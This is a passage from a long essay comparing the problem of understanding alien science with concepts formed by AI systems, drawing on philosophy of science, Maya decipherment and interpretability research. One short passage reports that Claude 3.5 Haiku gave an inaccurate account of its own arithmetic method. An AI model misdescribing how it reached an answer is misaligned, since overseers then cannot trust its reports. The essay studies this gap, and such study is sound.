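Kuhn answered Davidson differently. He thought that a person could, with enough effort and imagination, understand anything said in another language, but might not be able to translate it into their own. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called it incoherent to claim that Galileo's ideas were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Sankey replies that translation is a relation between two languages, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Bilingual people don't understand one of their languages by translating it into the other, and infants, as Kukla observed, learn their first language with nothing to translate it into.

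Someone who had learned an alien concept could presumably add the alien word to English. Sankey accepts this, since English has no fixed limits and already includes "phlogiston". But modern chemists can't use that word to name a substance, because according to modern chemistry no such substance exists. Kuhn thought that people who knew both vocabularies would have to keep them apart and always be clear about which one they were using. Davidson may be right that English could eventually express whatever an English speaker can learn, but extending English in this way would take more than a dictionary.

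So the surviving position is Kuhn's, that a theory can be untranslatable and still learnable. Davidson's argument remains a problem for anyone who claims to know of a science that humans could neither translate nor learn. We might recognise from the aliens' machines that they had such a science, but we couldn't say what it contained.

Kuhn's account of how students learn Newton's physics gives some idea of what learning an alien science would involve. They already have words for objects, places and times. They then learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples such as a stretched spring or a block of ice sliding across glass, and from laws that contain the new words. They can do this by either of two routes:

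- They can take it as given that force equals mass times acceleration, and measure mass by how strongly a body resists being accelerated. The law of gravity is then something they discover by observation.
- They can take the law of gravity as given, and measure mass by gravitational attraction. The law relating force to acceleration is then the discovery.

Students who took different routes will agree about every ordinary case. If the Moon strays from its predicted path, however, those who took the first route can change the law of gravity but not the law of motion, and the others can do the reverse. Similarly, a human who studied alien physics might pass every test the aliens set and still disagree with them about what to give up when a prediction failed.

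Rescher thought aliens might barely manage to teach us their science but couldn't explain it to us. Explaining something means putting it in terms the listener already has, while teaching can supply new terms. A modern chemist couldn't explain oxygen in the vocabulary of 1750, but could teach a chemist of that time about it in a laboratory. Chess grandmasters have learned new ideas from a program that could only show them moves. Rescher's distinction therefore fits well with Kuhn's, and it is less pessimistic than it sounds, because all scientists once learned their subject without having its concepts beforehand.

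The psychologist Susan Carey argued that this also happens in childhood. Many young children say that a very small piece of polystyrene weighs nothing, and they don't yet separate weight from density. Carey held that their concepts, like those of phlogiston chemistry, can't be translated into adult ones. *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu* objects to her use of the chemical example. If she is right about the children, most of them still learn the adult concepts by the time they leave school. But they have patient teachers with the same kind of brain, which we would lack if we were learning alien science from a radio message.

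### Greek learning and Maya writing

In the mid-1980s, NASA's researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence planned to listen for signals but not send any. When people asked what anyone could learn from a message hundreds of years old, the researchers replied that medieval Europe had learned from the ancient Greeks in the same way. The anthropologist Ben Finney thought the medieval scholars' task was trivial compared with learning from an extraterrestrial message. He and the historian Jerry Bentley examined the analogy in a paper in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015).

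There was always somebody who could read Greek science, and each time it was translated, somebody knew both languages. Byzantine scholars went on studying the original texts, and Muslim scholars translated many of them into Arabic. Jewish scholars who knew several languages then made many of the translations for western Europe. When versions that had passed through Arabic proved unsatisfactory, Thomas Aquinas commissioned new ones from the Greek.

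Finney and Bentley proposed Maya writing as a better comparison. The Maya developed it with little or no influence from Europe or Asia, and by the nineteenth century nobody could read it. The numbers were among the first parts that scholars deciphered. A dot stands for one and a bar for five, so two bars and three dots make 13. The system counts in twenties. The French priest Brasseur de Bourbourg began deciphering the numbers and calendar in the 1860s, and scholars later worked out the Maya's cycles for the Sun, the Moon and Venus. But the rest of the script remained unread until after 1952, when the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that many signs stood for syllables or other units of speech.

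The early success with numbers may even have delayed the reading of the rest of the script, because it encouraged scholars to think that every sign stood directly for an idea, with no connection to speech. A carved altar at Copán, in Honduras, shows sixteen kings of the city, but some scholars believed it showed a congress of astronomers. Most of the inscriptions turned out to be about rulers and their wars. When Finney presented this as a warning at a conference in Jerusalem in 1994, members of the audience lectured him on prime numbers. The astronomer Jean Heidmann said that aliens could simply transmit their encyclopaedia.

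But the numbers did help to show what the Maya texts were about. In 1960 the Russian-American scholar Tatiana Proskouriakoff noticed that the dates on each group of monuments at one Maya city covered no more than a human lifetime. She inferred that they recorded the births and reigns of rulers, although she couldn't read the words. She could do this only because she knew how long people live and that kings succeed one another. We wouldn't know how long the senders of an alien message live, or whether they have rulers, unless they told us.

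A message designed for strangers could avoid some of these problems. The mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist Richard Oehrle proposed a language that starts from the chemical elements, melting and boiling points and the behaviour of gases, and uses them to define units such as the gram and the kelvin. But this assumes that sender and receiver have the same list of elements. If European chemists had designed such a message in 1750, they would have listed water as an element, and we would have found no place for it in our periodic table. We could probably have worked out what they meant by comparing their boiling points with our own measurements.

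### What living informants add

Brasseur used a manuscript by Diego de Landa, a sixteenth-century bishop of Yucatán who had questioned Maya informants. Landa asked them for the Maya letter for each letter of the Spanish alphabet. The Maya had no alphabet, so the informants gave him signs whose sounds roughly matched the Spanish names of the letters. Brasseur took the list for an alphabet, and most of his readings of the ordinary text were wrong. Knorozov later recognised that the list contained syllables. It was a valuable key, but the informants had been dead for centuries when Brasseur misused it and couldn't correct him.

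The other help came from people who still speak Mayan languages. The archaeologist Michael Coe, whose account Finney and Bentley follow, claimed that nobody has ever translated a script without knowing the language behind it. His example is Etruscan, which survives in more than 10,000 inscriptions. Scholars can pronounce it but, he says, have never translated it. This is a little overstated, because they understand many of the short funerary texts. The language also doesn't need living relatives. Sumerian has none, but Babylonian scribes left lists of Sumerian words with translations into their own language, which scholars could already read. An alien message would have no such link to any language on Earth.

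A living teacher can also notice when a pupil has drawn the wrong conclusion and try another example. If the teacher lives 100 light years away, each correction takes 200 years. Some of what scientists know may not be in their texts. The blog essay *There are Some Things Words Can’t Describe* (2010) criticizes both Kuhn and Davidson for equating a conceptual scheme with a language and overlooking tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that none of the laboratories he studied had managed to build a new type of laser from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had already built one.

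Riner's *The Contact Hypothesis* describes more than thirty chiefdoms on the north-west coast of North America that exchanged feasts, gifts, tools and elements of their beliefs, although their languages belonged to seven families. This is good evidence that people don't need to share a whole conceptual scheme to cooperate. But these groups met face to face and had all experienced food shortages.

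The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem was much more pessimistic. Simons, in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, reads Lem's novels as an argument against the "myth of cognitive universality", the belief that we are ready to understand information of any kind. To learn about something alien, we would have to ask the right questions, but our questions and instruments come from categories we already have. If nothing in those categories corresponds to it, more data won't help. In *Solaris*, a living ocean responds to scientists' instruments but never in the same way twice, and long study produces no certain result. Simons thinks fatalism is only one possible conclusion, and the history of chemistry supports him. The chemists of 1750 also lacked the right questions, but their successors found them, partly because the calx of mercury gave off the same gas whenever anyone heated it. Lem's ocean never repeats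 itself like this, but a sender who wanted us to learn could repeat an example as often as necessary.

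## What have machines that form their own concepts shown so far?

The roboticist Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University built a program that analyses videos of moving objects and works out which quantities describe them. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that the program found the same number of quantities each time the researchers restarted it, but the quantities themselves were different. Lipson said he had always wondered whether an intelligent alien race would have discovered the same laws of physics as us, and Columbia concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

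### The double pendulum

The program looks for state variables, the smallest set of quantities that fixes how a physical system will develop. A single pendulum has two, the angle of its arm and the rate at which that angle is changing. A double pendulum, with a second arm hanging from the end of the first, has four. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find such variables from video alone, without giving the program any concept of an arm or an angle. Their method has three steps:

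1. **Predict the video.** A neural network takes two consecutive frames, compresses them into a shorter list of numbers, and expands the list into a prediction of the next two frames. It needs two frames because a single one shows where the arms are but not how fast they are moving.
2. **Count the variables.** Each frame consists of 49,152 numbers, and the compressed list is still far longer than it needs to be (64 numbers in one version). The researchers treat each list as a point in space and count its neighbours within some small distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it multiplies the number by four, and with four independent variables by 16.
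3. **Find the variables.** A second network compresses the list again, into exactly as many numbers as the second step found, and learns to rebuild the list from them.

For a single pendulum the estimate was 2.05, according to Motherboard, and for the double pendulum it was 4.7. Lipson thought 4.7 was close enough to four for a program that had only raw video. Ordinary rounding would give five, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This builds a small assumption from human physics into the result, and the assumption doesn't always hold. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a follow-up study, lists three variables for the wake behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid.

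The program also gave eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the right answers for these.

The researchers then tried to identify the double pendulum's four variables. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two matched nothing the team tried, including velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities. Chen was confident that the four variables were a valid set because the program's predictions were good, but he said that "we don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking".

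### Different variables or different physics?

A single pendulum shows how little a strange set of variables may mean. Let x be its angle and y the rate at which the angle is changing. If the swings are small and we choose a suitable unit of time, the pendulum obeys

x′ = y and y′ = −x

where the dash means "rate of change of". Now suppose that another physicist also uses y but has never thought of x, and uses p = x + y³ instead. This loses no information, since x = p − y³. Putting that into the two laws gives

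p′ = y − 3y²(p − y³) and y′ = y³ − p

These look like the laws of an unfamiliar force, but they make exactly the same predictions about the pendulum. The change from x to p is a recoding, a reversible change of variables that preserves every prediction.

The same is true of two angles and two angular velocities. If a rule F takes the state of the double pendulum to its state a moment later, and R is any recoding, then undoing R, applying F and reapplying R gives a rule that works just as well for the new variables. There are infinitely many recodings, and the program's third step doesn't favor one over another, as long as the second network can undo it. So it isn't surprising that the program didn't find the same variables after every restart.

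Chen and colleagues also have evidence that the two unidentified variables were part of a recoding. They trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four of the program's variables, using the correct values for 30 per cent of the data. The network recovered the two angles with errors of about 10 degrees, and the two angular velocities with errors of about 88 and 127 degrees per second. These errors are not small, but the network did much worse when it used four numbers from a simpler compression method. The velocities were probably spread across several of the program's variables, which is why the team could not find them by looking at one variable at a time.

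Some alternative descriptions lose information, so they aren't recodings of the original. Chen and colleagues suggest that kinetic and potential energy could replace the angle and angular velocity of a single pendulum. But an arm rising past a point has the same two energies as one falling past it at the same speed, so the energies don't determine what the arm will do next.

Two runs of the program therefore describe the same thing and get the same facts right, and one description can be translated into the other. They differ only in their concepts, but some concepts are more useful than others. The second pair of pendulum laws is harder to work with than the first. Mixed variables also suit only one system. If somebody removed the lower arm of a double pendulum, the angle of the upper arm would still be useful, but a mixture of both angles and both velocities would not. Physicists use angles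 and velocities partly because they work for so many systems, and the program was not selecting for that. When the 2024 study added the requirement that the variables change smoothly over time, the results were much more orderly.

### Do two networks learn the same mechanics?

Training a single network on several systems can encourage it to form more general concepts. Fu, Liu and Tegmark did this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), using problems from classical mechanics, for which human physicists already have two standard theories. Each theory derives an object's motion from a single function, which is kinetic energy plus potential energy in the Hamiltonian version and kinetic energy minus potential energy in the Lagrangian version.

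A weight on a spring shows how both can be right. If x is its position and y its velocity, then in suitable units the two functions are

H = ½y² + ½x² and L = ½y² − ½x²

Hamilton's rule gives the acceleration as minus the slope of H in the x direction, which is −x. In this case, Lagrange's rule gives it as the slope of L in the x direction, which is also −x.

In Fu and colleagues' design, a separate small network learns a master function for each system. A final layer, shared by all the systems, calculates 172 terms from the slopes and curvatures of that function and learns how much of each to use in predicting the acceleration. The possible combinations include the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian rules, along with a huge number that nobody has named.

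A network trained only on a weight on a spring used 42 terms, although −x alone would have been enough. Most of these terms were nearly the same quantity in different forms. Another network started with the spring and was then trained on a pendulum, a gravitational problem and a spring that obeys Einstein's theory of relativity. By the end, it used six terms for the original spring, down from 20. Training on more systems therefore produced a shorter theory, though still not as short as a physicist's.

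Fu and colleagues answer their title question with a qualified yes. They trained 50 networks on each system, differing only in their random starting numbers, and reduced each network's terms to their main pattern. Most of these patterns were strongly correlated. But for the simple systems, the main pattern was mostly the true acceleration, which every network had been trained to predict. Networks that predict it accurately will therefore have similar main patterns, whatever theories they have learned.

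In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues examined the master functions themselves, using 1,000 networks and up to six systems. They counted a network as Hamiltonian if it gave the two energies the same sign and as Lagrangian if it gave them opposite signs. More than 90 per cent were Hamiltonian after the simplest systems, but the balance shifted to Lagrangian when the researchers added harder ones. They took this to suggest that no third description of classical mechanics exists, at least among those their design allows.

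This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds. Hamilton's rule generally needs an object's momentum, but the networks received positions and velocities. With those inputs, only the Lagrangian stays accurate for the harder systems, so Fu and colleagues say the result is not very surprising. They had also built in the idea of a master function. Human physicists did not think of one before the eighteenth century, and an alien physicist might never have done so.

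The networks also came to rely on different terms when the researchers started with the harder systems. This gives a little support to Whiteson's suggestion that physics might look different if people had made the same discoveries in another order.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Networks can also make excellent predictions without having learned any general law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It then predicted the positions of planets in systems that were not in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

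Kepler could also predict orbits very well, and Newton later explained them by a force that applies to much else. To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around that law should need only a few examples. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer gave poor answers.

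The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used another program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly led to the correct law every time, so the method was able to find it.

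Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often misplaced pieces. Yet the legal moves on the incorrect board were often the same as on the real one. The network had apparently kept the distinctions it needed to predict legal moves and lost others.

This suggests that accurate tables of planetary positions would be poor evidence that aliens knew our law of gravity, since Ptolemy made good tables without it.

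### Is the force there after all?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training had destroyed the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment without the further training and looked for a weighted sum of the transformer's internal signals that would give the force on the planet.

Internò and colleagues tested this on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the range of the original training. The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the answers of a network given the further training. A weighted sum of the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the transformer had done part of the calculation. They also found a likely cause of the damage. The data for the further training included stars of only one mass, and during that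 training the network lost much of its information about speed and distance. When they searched for a formula to fit their own readings, they got 1/r² plus a complicated leftover expression.

The figure of 0.91 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose which layer of the network to read by comparing the layers on the same 50 test sets. A more basic problem, which Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, is that it may be possible to read many different quantities from a network's signals, including some that the network doesn't use. Both groups could therefore be right, since the transformer may contain a good approximation to the force and still not use it when learning a new task.

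Internò and colleagues could look for the force because Newton had already described it. The same method would miss a useful concept that no human had thought of.

### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated in *From Kepler to Newton* why the transformer had not learned Newton's law more clearly. Part of the problem was how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own label, with nothing to show that label 3,000 is next to label 3,001. The network therefore had to learn the layout of space from the data, and it did so only roughly.

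Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They added random errors to the positions during training so the network would learn to recover from its own small mistakes. Then they varied the number of past positions it could use, and searched its internal signals for the gravitational force and for the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | Fit to the force (R²) | Fit to the ellipse (R²) |
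|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A little mechanics explains the difference. If the time step Δt is short, a planet's next position is roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the pull of gravity. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. Using more positions also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

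This is the clearest experimental support so far for Rescher's view that science depends on the inquirers as well as on nature. The same law of gravity generated the data in both cases, but the length of the network's memory determined which concepts it formed. A species with a short memory and no written records might think of forces before orbits.

But in this experiment the two sets of concepts are nearly recodings of each other. All the planets orbited a star of the same gravitational strength, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse together with the planet's place and direction on it determines its position and velocity. The difference would matter more if there were a second large planet. In Newtonian terms, we could add its pull to the star's, but there is no similar way to add two ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks with Newtonian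 concepts would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

### Models of matter

Scientists now use much larger networks to predict the behaviour of real molecules, materials and proteins. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares networks with different designs, training tasks and types of input. The networks' internal descriptions of the same structures were significantly alike, and the better the networks performed, the more alike their descriptions were. This is roughly what a convergent realist would predict.

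The result may depend on how researchers compare the descriptions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by Li and Walsh, who took individual atoms in crystals and listed the other atoms that each network represented most similarly. The lists from different networks had almost nothing in common. The paper suggests the two findings may conflict because the researchers used different criteria or data, or looked at different levels of detail. Two networks might group materials in broadly similar ways but differ on which individual atoms are alike.

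A similar pattern appears when researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to divide one network's signals into separate features. If they run the tool twice from different random starting points, only some of the features match. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports a suggestion by Shi and colleagues that many of the unmatched features lie in the same few dimensions, which each run has divided along different axes. This would be another case of recoding, like two people giving directions across the same town, one by compass points and the other by "uphill" and "towards the river".

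Agreement between these networks is also less independent than it looks, because many of them learn from the results of the same kind of quantum-mechanical calculation. They may partly be converging on the physics that people used to produce the data.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have trained many small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. These experiments test whether simple systems that solve the same problem tend to solve it in the same way, which is close to what Minsky's sparseness principle predicts. Because people set the task and supply the answers, the experiments can't show whether a network would take up arithmetic by itself.

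*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods. In the first, called the clock, a network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. It stores an angle u as the two numbers cos u and sin u, and the familiar formulas from trigonometry give the sum:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The second method, called the pizza, also places the numbers around a dial but takes the point halfway between the two being added. For 8 and 6, or 9 and 5, this point lies towards 7. For 12 and 2, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. All pairs that add up to 2 on this dial have their halfway points on the line through 1 and 7. Every other answer has its own line through the centre, and together the lines cut the dial into slices. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which line the point is on.

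The pizza method works poorly for numbers opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their halfway point is at the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks often make up for this by running several imperfect copies of the method at once. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) compares the clock method to the way people read a clock, but calls the pizza method "unfamiliar, but interpretable". The method a network learns depends on its design, including its width and the strength of its attention, the component that combines information from different inputs. A gradual change in design can cause a sudden switch between methods.

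*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that the two methods, which at first looked like evidence against a single natural way of doing arithmetic, are both versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 1 to 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

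The pizza network in this study did addition on a dial with 59 numbers. Because 59 is prime, it has no divisors other than 1 and itself. One group of the network's neurons instead responded to numbers about four apart, which narrowed the answer to roughly one number in four. Other groups used different spacings, and the right answer was the one that best fitted all the groups. The study found the same pattern in a clock network.

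*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification in terms of shapes. Each of the two inputs is a point on a circle, so the pair corresponds to a point on the surface of a doughnut. The answer is also a point on a circle. The paper hypothesizes that the networks all map the doughnut to the circle in the same way overall but take different intermediate steps.

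Whether there is one method or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The description in terms of shapes is so general that it nearly restates the problem, and any correct method that places numbers round a circle has to fit it. The claim about remainders is more informative because a network could have solved the problem differently, for instance by memorising every answer, which is how networks begin before they develop a more general method.

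These results support Minsky to the extent that the networks found a small number of closely related methods. But the networks reach the answer through angles and distances, not by counting as Minsky's small machines did. How simple a method is seems to depend on the hardware, so Atiyah's jellyfish might have found the pizza method easier than counting.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People have also tried to learn a network's concepts without first translating them. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong human players might not have. The journal PNAS published a version in 2025.

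The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the network's signals and searched for patterns that helped explain why AlphaZero chose one line of play over another. A concept then had to be teachable, meaning a weaker version of the program could improve by studying positions in which the concept was prominent. It also had to be new, which they judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

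In the next stage, four top grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The researchers had not given them a definition of the concepts, and had only the patterns and the examples themselves.

This is a small study, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. But it is a case of learning without translation, which Kuhn thought possible. Unlike a chess move, a list of four numbers doesn't show what anyone could do with it, so the double-pendulum team had no comparable way to learn its program's variables.

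The grandmasters also had advantages that a student of alien science would lack. They shared a board, rules and a goal with AlphaZero, and they could check a new idea by playing it out. The researchers had also selected the concepts for being easy to teach, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts the grandmasters could not have learned.

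## What does the debate about aliens imply for concepts found by AI?

Minsky meant his argument from limited resources to apply to all problem-solvers, "intelligent or not", including neural networks. A network has a fixed number of adjustable connections, so it can't store everything in its training data and has to rely on a limited number of features. Most of the arguments about aliens therefore also apply to machine-discovered concepts, meaning variables, features or rules that an AI system formed in learning and nobody programmed into it. Researchers can also test the arguments on AI systems.

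If the sparseness principle holds for networks, they should match each other and us on small, exact structures, and differ more as the structures become complicated. The results so far roughly fit, since networks found closely related methods for clock arithmetic but differed on individual atoms in crystals. But Minsky's limits are different for machines. People prefer short formulas because they can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. A network that combines thousands of numbers in one step gains much less from a short formula and may learn a long one that works, like the network that used 42 terms for a weight on a spring.

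Rescher expected alien sciences to differ from ours in their mathematics, topics and concepts. In AI, the counterpart of mathematics is a network's architecture, which determines which calculations are easy for it. The counterpart of topics is its training objective and data, which determine which parts of the world it has to get right. Its concepts are its learned features. Rescher doubted that anyone could separate nature's contribution to a science from the inquirers'. With networks, researchers can partly separate the two by changing one factor and holding the others fixed, as Liu and colleagues did with the length of a network's memory.

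For AI, Kukla's selection problem is whether a model has learned the truths we know or other ones. Tests of AI systems tend to hide this problem because people write them about things they already know. Suppose a network has 1,000 useful features, and researchers look for 100 human concepts and find 90, each in a separate feature. They could report finding 90 per cent of the concepts, but those match only 9 per cent of the network's features. The other 910 features might represent familiar concepts that nobody looked for, or truths that no human knows.

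Baker argued that aliens who can signal to us by radio probably share some of our physics. Companies likewise release only models that are useful to people, and they would never release one that had learned an entirely different set of truths. So the models we know are probably much more like us than most possible learners would be.

### Agreement learned from human text

The comparison with aliens is weakest for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from text that people wrote. A language model's training text includes Maxwell's equations many times, with worked examples, while any aliens who had them would have had to discover them.

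Suppose a model would give the standard answer to 99 per cent of physics questions if it had merely absorbed the textbooks, and would do equally well if every good learner were bound to reach the same physics. We then couldn't use its answers to determine which explanation is correct. Weinberg's appeal to the agreement of physicists from every nation had the same weakness, although the physicists, unlike the model, could do their own experiments.

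Networks that learn from video or planetary positions do not rely on textbooks, but humans still design them. For language models, a cleaner test would be to train one only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes it. A model trained only on text up to 1900 that worked out relativity would be very impressive. But it would have learned about electromagnetic fields from human authors, so its success would be evidence about whether the next step in human physics was inevitable, not about whether aliens would have taken the earlier steps.

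### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, mathematics seemed to offer a better test, because OpenAI published answers to questions that no human had answered. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that nearly all the results came from one agent with a single instruction, though some took several attempts.

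The model presumably had no finished answers to copy, but it could draw on plenty of human ideas, and the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. The trick, and two papers that rely on it, appear in the model's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". Toyo Keizai also reports that, by one engineer's count, 37 of the manuscripts cite the Kyoto geometer Osamu Fujino 120 times in total.

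Missing citations can make a model look more independent than it is. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The company had said that nobody had made progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade.

Some of the manuscripts were also wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that the company amended several others because mistakes had invalidated their results. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's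 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he worries about those without a Lean version.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. For the question about aliens, the failures might be more informative than the successes, because they would help show whether the model struggles with the same things as human mathematicians.

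The manuscripts address open problems that mathematicians care about, so the model and its readers shared topics from the start. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, those questions may be better evidence than any of the model's answers of how a machine's interests differ from ours.

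### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary written proof. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day. But the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it.

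The evidence so far suggests that the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is more ordinary than a first piece of alien mathematics. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Financial Times, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London credits much of the achievement to human mathematics, because the proof rests on structures that people had built. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge joked about making the proof as long as possible and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

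He seems to have been right. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the code to some 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, the original would take more than 20 years to read, while the short version would take about five weeks to read and presumably longer to understand.

Kuhn thought that people could learn a theory they couldn't translate. The Riemann proof is closer to the reverse, because every line follows from axioms and definitions that people can look up, yet nobody has learned why the theorem is true. Difficulty in following an AI's work is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are new. Lee's senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, but bad writing could explain that.

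### Taking a model apart

Researchers can look inside an AI model, which they could not do with a distant alien. They can also restart the model, alter it and ask it questions. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a feature in Claude that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions, which was good evidence that they had interpreted the feature correctly.

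The same method works on features that nobody can interpret. If removing a feature makes the model's predictions worse, the model was using it. Researchers can therefore have good reason to think that a model has a concept before they can translate it, which Davidson's argument about languages would not lead us to expect.

Asking the model how it works is less reliable. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its features estimated the answer's rough size, while others determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from human text but developed its own method during training. From its answer alone, we would have concluded that it adds as we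 do.

A similar gap has appeared in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean code, which a computer had checked, doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, someone who studied the paper would not learn the argument that the computer checked.

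### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, expects a wide variety of learners to find roughly the same summaries of the world, an idea he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas may contain 10²³ molecules, but their individual movements have hardly any predictable effect on the other side of the room. The gas's temperature and pressure do have predictable effects there, so any learner with limited memory has a reason to track them. In a 2021 post, Wentworth claimed that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, and that the ones learners converge on are the ones people use in everyday thought.

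Wentworth and David Lorell proved a more precise result in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025). It concerns two learners who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are two batches of 1,000 tosses of a bent coin. One learner's variable, M, accounts for the whole connection between the batches, so anyone who knows M learns nothing about the second batch from seeing the first. The other learner's variable, R, is something that anyone can work out from either batch alone. The theorem states that R must then be a function of M. A simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

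1. Once M is fixed, the two batches are independent of each other.
2. R calculated from the first batch always equals R calculated from the second.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So fixing M also fixes R.

If each learner's variable meets both conditions, each learner can calculate the other's variable from its own, so the two variables are recodings of each other. For example, one learner might store the chance of heads as 0.6 while the other stores the odds, 1.5. A thousand tosses give the chance only to within a percentage point or two, but a version of the theorem allows for small errors.

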